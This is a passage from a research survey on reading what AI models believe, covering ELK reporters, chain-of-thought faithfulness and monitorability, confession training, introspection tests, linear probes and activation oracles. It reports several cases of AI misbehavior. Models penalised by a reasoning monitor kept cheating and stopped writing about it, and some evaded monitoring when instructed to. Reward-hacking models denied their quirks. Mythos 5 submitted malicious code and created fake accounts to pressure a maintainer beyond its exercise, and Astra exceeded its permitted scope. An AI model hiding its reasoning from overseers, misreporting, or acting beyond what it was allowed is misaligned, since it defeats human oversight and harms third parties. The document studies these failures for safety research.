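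In another proposal, the predictor gives the reporter's description of the vault to a program that reasons as a person would, and uses the program's conclusions. A human simulator would gain nothing from this, because it has already done the same reasoning. But a false description might get the predictor more useful help than an accurate one. The reporter could describe a nonexistent computer in the corner of the room that is running exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and say that its output will decide what happens next. The program would then carry out that calculation.

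*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on a similar incentive. Its proposed AI has to state the hidden facts behind its predictions in plain language. Training favors statements that make the predictions more accurate and penalizes stated probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. The design also separates statements of fact from statements about what someone would say, so that an overseer can ask what is true without being told what someone would say.

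The proposal is presented as only a partial solution, since it covers only what the AI can put into words. Consistency may also be too weak a test. Christiano and colleagues had considered consistency checks for reporters and suspected that some false but consistent story would always be available. They called this argument far from conclusive, because keeping such a story consistent across many questions might take more computation than telling the truth.

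### Right answers under the wrong interpretation

A reporter could also read the predictor's state without simulating anyone, and still misread it. Suppose the state is 1,000 numbers and people have labelled 20 cases. Some weighted sum of the numbers will almost certainly match all 20 labels, even if a coin toss decided each label. A formula for "the diamond is in the vault" could therefore fit every label while tracking something else, such as whether the lights are on.

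In logic, the general form of this problem is that a set of sentences can be true under many interpretations, and the sentences alone do not determine which one the speaker intended. The predictor cannot correct its reporter the way a foreign speaker can correct a translator.

More labels and a preference for simple formulas would remove most accidental matches. The formula that tracks the lights fails the first time someone switches them off with the diamond still in place. But a formula that tracks whether a person would *think* the diamond is there matches every label that people can supply, so this reply does not rule out the human simulator.

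Christiano and colleagues narrow the problem to clear cases of knowledge, in which something inside the predictor reliably varies with the diamond's location and the predictor forecasts well *because* of this relationship. This criterion excludes arbitrary formulas, which play no part in the forecasts. However, the researchers use it to judge imagined cases and do not know how to test whether a given network meets it.

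Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal comes closer to a test. It makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", reruns the later computation, and checks whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. If the reporter had been tracking the lights, those answers might no longer make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the state for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats them as a description of the imagined situation and simulates what a person would say about that situation.

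Developers could also train the reporter on the judgments of specialists who study what the parts of a network do. The reporter would then learn to use the predictor's structure, but it would also learn any systematic mistakes the specialists make.

### What feedback on answers can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of ARC's argument into a theorem. They use the causal influence diagrams that Everitt, a coauthor, and his colleagues had applied to input tampering. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable given its observations. They prove that under suitable conditions, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent are also the truthful ones, so rewarding truthful answers looks like a way to get honest ones.

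In one of their examples, an agent learns to say whether pieces of software code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. Later, the agent has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such situations:

- If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally will reproduce the engineer's judgments, including the mistakes.
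- If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the engineer. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

The second result is that training *may* go wrong, but it does not establish how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that use more than the agent's answers, such as penalizing computation or checking the agent's activations. ARC's counterexamples are reasons to doubt particular methods of this kind, but they do not prove that all such methods fail.

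Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables, so the two kinds of reporter can get equal scores even without an ontology mismatch. But when concepts are shared, direct translation may be little more than looking up a value, so a penalty on complexity could work quite well. ARC's worst case is harder because it makes honest translation complex. How much this matters in practice depends on how far the concepts of capable networks differ from ours, which neither work establishes.

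### Asking for a better evaluator

Several entrants in ARC's contest suggested training the reporter on the judgments of a series of better and better evaluators, hoping it would extend the series to the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might learn to simulate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still makes mistakes. Labelling each judgment with its evaluator's quality would stop the reporter from always simulating the same evaluator. However, no training example shows how to respond to a quality level above that of any real evaluator, and the reporter might treat such a label as an error in the data.

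Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a version of this with language models. In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether it is correct. Each prompt states how easily the user can sway the evaluator (the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*). If the user's answer is wrong, the model gets 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

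The trained model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit. The results varied widely, though, and in three of the nine training runs the model kept agreeing with the user much as before.

This problem is much easier than the vault. Whenever *s* was below 1, the truthful answer already earned more, so the test required the model to continue a pattern that training had rewarded. The researchers could also check every sum.

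In their other experiment, they trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The original model, before this training, reached 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

### Models that hide what they know

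Other researchers test methods on models that give a wrong answer even though they can demonstrably give the right one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models that make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. The researchers trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' activations, and measured how well the probes separated true statements from false ones. On this measure, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between prompts where the model answers truthfully and prompts where it does not, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

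An overseer may be able to notice that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. Christiano has also proposed looking for cases where a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. In the vault, the predictor normally forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there, and a forecast that depends on a fake picture should involve different computation. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a test of this idea on the quirky models. The researchers fitted a detector using only easy questions and tested it on hard ones. It distinguished the model's two ways of answering with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

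These results show that a model's correct answer can remain readable when its output is wrong. But the researchers had to know the correct answers to the "hard" questions to measure success. They also trained the models to answer correctly in some contexts and incorrectly in others, which favors keeping the two answers distinct. A predictor that has learned something unknown to people might not store it in a form that is as easy to read.

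In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) asked a model to report on itself. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a supposed preference for mentioning countries' populations, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of parameters that stay off while the model answers and are then switched on for it to review its answer. They trained these parameters on honest reviews of conduct that did not involve the invented quirks.

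The reviewer classified 96% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. Some of its reviews named the quirk the model had exploited, which an outsider could not have known. This is good evidence that the model's hidden knowledge became available. However, the best version reprocesses the whole conversation with the extra parameters switched on, which slightly changes the activations. Versions that read the original activations scored 85 to 87%, and those figures matter more to an overseer who wants to know the belief behind a particular answer.

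Models that researchers have trained to lie may be easier to catch than models that learned to mislead during ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, point out that an implanted behavior may be narrow and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that probes that recognized many kinds of false statement missed sycophantic lies, which tell listeners what they want to hear and so resemble the answers of a human simulator. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well, but this training requires labelled examples of each.

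Casademunt and colleagues therefore studied Chinese language models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often state falsehoods about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. The researchers checked responses to 90 questions against a list of more than 1,500 facts. Training a model to be honest about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to make it more truthful. When they asked a censored model whether its own responses were false, it judged them nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did.

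Nothing they tried removed all the false answers, although the facts were ones that people already knew and could express in ordinary language.

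## What reasoning text and self-reports reveal

The easiest way to find out what a language model believes is to read what it writes. Most leading models write some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an overseer can also ask a model directly what it believes. Neither method needs a simulator or access to activations. But without a belief bottleneck, nothing forces the model to act on what it wrote, and its reply to a question about its beliefs may have little to do with the belief it acted on.

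### How a faithfulness test works

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. The text alone doesn't show whether it does, so researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A, and another was an answer placed in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

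Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

Results for newer models vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's tests of 12 models with published parameters, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Faithfulness also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An overseer who had tested only harmful hints would have concluded that R1 nearly always reports what influences it.

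Researchers can also edit the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and then check whether the answer changes. If a model reaches the same answer after a step is corrupted, it probably wasn't relying on that step. One such study, cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found that steps stopped affecting the answer 70 to 85% of the way through the text. The text after that point still reads like reasoning, even though the model's answer is already fixed.

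Editing a model's chain of thought shows whether the model uses what it wrote, while planting a hint in the prompt shows whether it left out something it used. A chain of thought can pass one test and fail the other, and a hint test covers only the influences researchers thought to plant.

### Which rewards keep reasoning informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning text is informative. A transformer can do only so much computation before it produces the next token, so it has to write down intermediate steps to solve hard problems. Models have also been bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to. Training can weaken both reasons.

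The mildest approach is to reward only outcomes and leave the reasoning ungraded. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It hid that model's reasoning from users largely to avoid pressure to make the text presentable.

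But rewarding outcomes doesn't give the model a reason to disclose anything either. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on hard problems this way, its faithfulness rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without affecting accuracy. Both results are possible because this reward reinforces whatever text precedes a right answer, whether or not that text is a full account of the model's reasoning.

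Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions with a planted hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for choosing that answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of this experiment they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Copying an answer takes no intermediate steps, so the models could do it without writing about the hint.

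Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks is riskier. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model during programming tasks. This caught cheating far more often than checking the model's actions and outputs alone. They then penalized the model in training whenever GPT-4o found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A little of this training reduced cheating, but with more, the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. It could avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by leaving the incriminating text out.

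Some of this pressure can be indirect. Pachocki notes that models now reason while also talking to people, working with other AIs and using tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is getting harder to keep the reasoning separate from what they grade.

Rewarding brevity removes text that the model doesn't need to get the answer. Admissions such as "I'm only guessing" or "the professor's opinion decided this" are usually unnecessary in this sense and may disappear early, though the evidence is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a reader could usually still tell when a hint had swayed an answer after moderate compression. But when a model writes almost nothing, the reader has little to check, and this has become a practical problem.

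### How much GPT-6 Astra writes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reported a substantial drop in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. The company measures this with a set of tests it introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). After Astra finishes a task, another model acts as a monitor and tries to determine something about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The monitor sees Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. The monitor's score depends both on detecting the behavior when it occurred and on not flagging it when it didn't, so flagging every case doesn't earn a high score.

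According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. At medium effort, they scored lower on almost every test. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. It produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often, and shorter ones tended to omit the evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap disappeared when both models wrote at length.

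Two tests still showed a gap at greater lengths. In Patient Opinion, a set of health questions, information that researchers added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did, so a reader of the answers would have learned more about what influenced Astra than a reader of the reasoning. In the other test, which used impossible programming tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as getting around the rules.

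Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so a reader could not have found the belief behind the answer in its reasoning text.

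Astra undermines both of Korbak's reasons, because it can keep information out of its reasoning and can do more without writing any. OpenAI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, suggesting that the length of task a model can handle without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the steps of a hard problem inside unrelated text, so its reasoning should remain most useful on tasks too difficult to do without it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

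OpenAI considered Astra safe to release because it misbehaved less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The monitor reads both reasoning and actions, and it is generally worse at detecting what Astra is doing, so missed cases may account for some of the decline. But they probably don't explain the whole difference, because the most destructive actions are usually visible without any reasoning.

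### The dispute over the cause

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token. Fortune (2026) explained the worry that part of the reasoning would then never appear in words. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, warned in Tech Brew that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

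OpenAI disputed the report. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but denied that this was intentional. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026).

Repeating layers would not necessarily hide much of a model's reasoning. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, points out that it adds computation before each token, as extra layers in a larger model would, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It may let the model write fewer steps, but so does making the model bigger. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that the loops do not build up a hidden memory across a whole answer, which limits how much reasoning can go unwritten, but it still treats the design as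 a step toward more opaque reasoning.

OpenAI has not found the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The company is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain it, and "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, and it tends to rise along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Developers could remove a reward that discourages reasoning, but if the model writes less because it has become more capable, the problem will probably get worse with each generation.

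### Rewarding honest confessions

An overseer who can't rely on the reasoning can ask the model for a report afterward. Ordinary training makes such reports unreliable, because a model that admits to taking a shortcut may lose the reward for its answer. OpenAI researchers Joglekar, Chen and colleagues tried to remove this conflict in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After GPT-5 Thinking answers, they ask it for a confession, an account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test therefore keeps the reward for its answer and earns more by admitting that it cheated.

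In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If it had misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have left 22% of its misbehavior unconfessed. Training made confessions only modestly more honest. Most failures to confess seemed to happen because the model didn't realize it had done anything wrong, and rewarding honesty does little about that.

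The method depends on honesty being the easiest way to get a good score. This is plausible when the grader can see that the model has tampered with a test, since a denial would contradict the record. When the grader can't check, a convincing denial may score just as well, which is the human simulator problem again. The separation of rewards also applies only during training. If an overseer shuts down agents that confess, an agent trying to finish its task has a reason not to confess, however much the grader would have rewarded honesty.

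### Whether models can observe their own states

A model's self-reports can cover only what the model can detect about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability at Anthropic with a method called concept injection. The researcher records the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as bread, and adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The researcher then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. Because the concept doesn't appear in the conversation, the model can't identify it from the text.

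Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best and sometimes named the concept correctly. Even at the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered no. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it answered yes more often. This suggests that the answer depended on the model's earlier state, and not just on whether the word fit. A change to the activations can therefore make a model give a false account of its intentions with no sign of insincerity.

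Some of these results may have a less interesting explanation. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) points out that an injection may make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including "Did you detect an injection?" But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports models that detected a moderate share of injections and never claimed to detect one that wasn't there. This is evidence against a general tendency to say "yes", which should have produced some false alarms, but not against a tendency caused by the injection itself. The paper also reports that no single linear effect inside the network accounted for detection. Detection was strongest when models were in their usual role as an assistant, so it probably depends heavily on the training that comes after text prediction.

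In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reassessed a year of this work by repeating the experiments on many models, and judged the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of what had looked like introspection. Models also often deny having mental states because they identify as an AI, which affects their answers whether or not they detected anything. Shiller doesn't rule out introspection. The most promising models belong to companies that don't let outsiders inject concepts into them, and Shiller argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

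Models are also poor judges of more ordinary facts about themselves. In quick tests published the same week, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that leading models could identify their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. Models barely revised their estimates when given web access and coding tools to test themselves. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come largely from training data about older models. If so, a fluent self-description could be mostly a guess about what AI models are like.

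A model that detected every injected concept might still be unable to identify why it acts as it does. Detecting that "bread" is active is much simpler than identifying which of several beliefs led to a decision.

### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, UK AISI ran an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

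In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid arguments for this. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

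One explanation is that the attacking model really believed its targets were simulated. A copy that answers a question hasn't spent hours failing at the exercise, and Smolin and Wilder found that copies of a model can reach different beliefs after different reasoning. Both reports would then be sincere. Alternatively, the model was already inclined to attack and produced "the targets are simulated" as a justification. Pachocki describes this as motivated reasoning, in which training on very hard goals teaches a model to adjust acceptable-looking thoughts until they permit what it needs to do. He thinks recent incidents with another company's model were probably an example.

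The findings of Järviniemi and colleagues count against taking the model's stated reason at face value, because its arguments were invalid and its answers to direct questions often contradicted it. The findings don't settle which explanation is right, and they can't rule out unstated beliefs about being tested. A more direct test would change the fact in question, for instance by giving the model clear evidence that the target is a real person, and see whether it still attacks.

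UK AISI ran a related test on GPT-6 Astra, again with simulated targets. In the subset of runs most likely to lead to trouble, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed, but often went beyond it anyway. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even in some cases where it had identified them as automated in its reasoning. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, such attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. The rules did affect Astra's choices, but mainly when they left little room for interpretation.

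A sincere-sounding report can therefore show that a model has information and can state it. Mythos 5 could report to the researchers that an attack would harm real people, and an overseer who had asked in time could have used that answer to stop the attack. But the answer poorly predicted what Mythos 5 would do if nobody intervened. To predict that, an overseer has to vary the facts and watch the model's actions, or look for the belief in its activations.

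## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

An overseer who can't rely on what a model writes can try to read its activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Researchers have built three main tools for this. A linear probe turns activations into a number, an activation oracle answers questions about them, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes them in words. These tools can read only beliefs that the activations contain.

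### How beliefs get into a network

Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks to output only one number, the expected reward, but the networks also came to encode much of the correct belief. In the main tasks, that belief was a list of 25 numbers, one for each hidden state. Two internal units were enough to predict reward, so the networks didn't strictly need the fuller belief.

A linear formula could also recover part of the belief from the untrained networks, because a large random network responds to its inputs in so many ways that some combination of its numbers will match almost any target. Hennig and colleagues therefore also looked at how the networks' states changed over time. In their tasks, a smell signaled that a reward was coming. The correct belief took up to 14 time steps to return to its resting state after a smell, but only 10 after a reward. Every trained network also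 took longer to settle after a smell than after a reward, but the untrained networks did not.

Shai and colleagues used a similar formula on small transformers:

b ≈ Wa + c

Here *a* is the list of activations, *b* is the correct posterior, and *W* and *c* are the weights and offsets that minimize the error. For their process with three hidden states, the correct posteriors form a fractal pattern inside a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Applying the formula to the network's 64 activations produced the same pattern. When the researchers fitted the formula on 20% of the inputs, it was still accurate on the other 80%. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

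For the process in which different beliefs led to the same next-symbol prediction, the final layer did not contain the full belief. The researchers could read it only by combining the activations of all the layers. The final layer only has to predict the next symbol, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction can be lost before that layer. An overseer who reads only one layer may therefore miss a belief that is represented in other layers.

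Piotrowski and colleagues reported the same kind of geometry in 2025. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extended the work to sequences that several hidden processes produce together. For these sequences, the network represents its belief about each process in a nearly separate part of the activations, which should make it easier to read one belief without the others.

The experiments above all used artificial symbols. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead hid a variable in ordinary prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea shifted its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. Each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents, without any information about the directions, and computed the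 exact posterior for comparison.

A linear probe on the new transformer accounted for 49% of the variation in the posterior. It picked the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact posterior and 12.5% for guessing. But the probe still accounted for 41% in a comparison network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random. Most of what the probe read therefore came from the evidence in recent words, and only a little from what the network had learned about how the hidden variable moves.

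When a model is trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them in Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few recurring features. Levinson looked for groups of features that together behave like probabilities over three or four states. If a group really encodes a mixture of states, the whole mixture should predict the next token better than any single feature does.

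Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test in at least one of two versions, and none of three random groups did. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Pushing the model's activations along the candidate groups usually changed its text no more reliably than pushing along the random ones. The candidate groups also seemed to concern grammar and style, such as whether a passage is in the first or third person, which is very different from a belief about whether a software change will break a company's billing system.

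### Linear probes

The most common probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + c))

Here *w* is the list of weights, w·a is the sum of each weight times its activation, and *c* is an offset. To build a probe for "the door is locked", a researcher collects situations where it is known whether the door is locked and records the network's activations at a chosen layer and token. An algorithm then adjusts *w* and *c*, but not the network, until *p* is close to 1 for locked doors and close to 0 for unlocked ones.

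Suppose a network had only two activations, which are typically (3, 1) when the door is locked and (1, 2) when it is not. The weights (2, −1) and the offset −2.5 separate the two cases:

- For (3, 1), the total is 2 × 3 − 1 − 2.5 = 2.5, and p ≈ 0.92.
- For (1, 2), the total is 2 × 1 − 2 − 2.5 = −2.5, and p ≈ 0.08.
- For a new case with activations (2.5, 1), the total is 1.5, and p ≈ 0.82.

The activations (3.5, 3) also give a total of 1.5, because the increases in the two numbers cancel out. The probe can't tell these last two cases apart, even if the difference between them matters to the agent.

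The 0.82 is the probe's estimate, and the agent may act on a different probability. Researchers usually train such probes with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a well-fitted probe estimates how often the door is locked when the activations look like this. Shai and colleagues came closer to reading a belief because they fitted their formula to posteriors instead of facts, but this requires someone who can compute the posteriors.

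In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) accept this limitation and define a model's internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can find when the model is about to act. They trained probes on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss as these models played games with hidden information, such as a form of poker, and also asked the models directly what they believed. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own statements. The exception was a word-guessing game. The secret words, unlike playing cards, have no order, so the researchers could not use their standard probe and instead compared the activations with the model's own representation of each word.

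A probe can appear to find a belief when it is computing the answer itself. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula directly to the information in the prompt. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each move, which takes little more than counting past moves. But it was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the models must have computed those themselves.

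The models made poor use of the information in their activations. Choosing the best action given the decoded beliefs would have improved the result in about 95% of games. An overseer with a probe could therefore learn more about the hidden cards than the model's play suggests, but still predict its next move poorly.

It also matters when the overseer takes the reading. Okcu and colleagues trained probes on gpt-oss-20b in their maze, once at the end of the prompt and once at the end of the model's reasoning. These are the percentages of correct readings for situations that the probes had not seen in training:

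| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| The agent's exact cell | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| The agent's cell, to within one step | 95.5 | 60.8 |

The model's beliefs were harder to decode after it had reasoned, but its actions fit them better. Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its decoded belief. The loss was 0.47 when they forced an immediate answer and 0.27 after reasoning. The model had typically settled on a move halfway through its reasoning, so by the end it may no longer have needed a precise representation of the maze.

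A probe takes so little computation that it can run on every token, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe only computes a weighted sum of them. Labelling takes more work, because each new question needs its own labelled examples. If people can label only the cases they can judge, the probe may learn to read what a person would conclude rather than what the model believes, like the human simulator in the diamond vault example.

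### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about the original model's activations. An overseer can ask it a new question without training another probe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B.

To ask about three activations from layer 18, a researcher writes a prompt with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes this prompt, software adds one of the saved activations to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder. It does this after the second layer, using the formula

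h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where *h* is the oracle's activation, *v* is the saved one, and the bars stand for length. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. A saved activation of (0, 200) shrinks to (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9). This scaling is useful because activations from different places can differ greatly in size. The remaining layers then process the prompt as usual, and the oracle writes its answer.

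Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions the original model had received, such as to act like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. This third kind needs no labels, because the text supplies the answer. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for Llama.

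The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Other models followed instructions hidden in encoded text, and the oracle identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from secret-keeping models. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a simple method that needs no activations did better than the oracle. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a user's message, such as "The secret is...", and let it write the rest.

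An oracle may answer even if the activations contain nothing relevant, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. It may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and reason from that. Its answer is then its own inference about the text rather than what the other model had concluded.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions to discourage this. A separate model splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text that the original model had written, supplied activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations. Together these changes raised their benchmark score, adjusted for guessing, from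 0.244 to 0.435, with the new questions making the largest difference.

Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal, but say the oracles became much easier to use because their answers were less vague and contained fewer invented details. The oracles still often make things up. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

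The probabilities an oracle gives to "yes" and "no" can also contain useful information that its one-word answer leaves out. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle nearly always answered "no", so it was right half the time, no better than guessing. Its probabilities separated flattering from non-flattering cases much better, with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Further training on narrow tasks didn't make the oracles better than simple linear probes. A probe is still the better choice if an overseer has a fixed question and enough labelled examples.

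### Natural language autoencoders

Probes and oracles are useful only to someone who knows what to ask. An NLA describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models at Anthropic. Each NLA consists of two models:

- The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
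- The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the explanation must have carried much of its information. The researchers measure this by the share of variance recovered:

share = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

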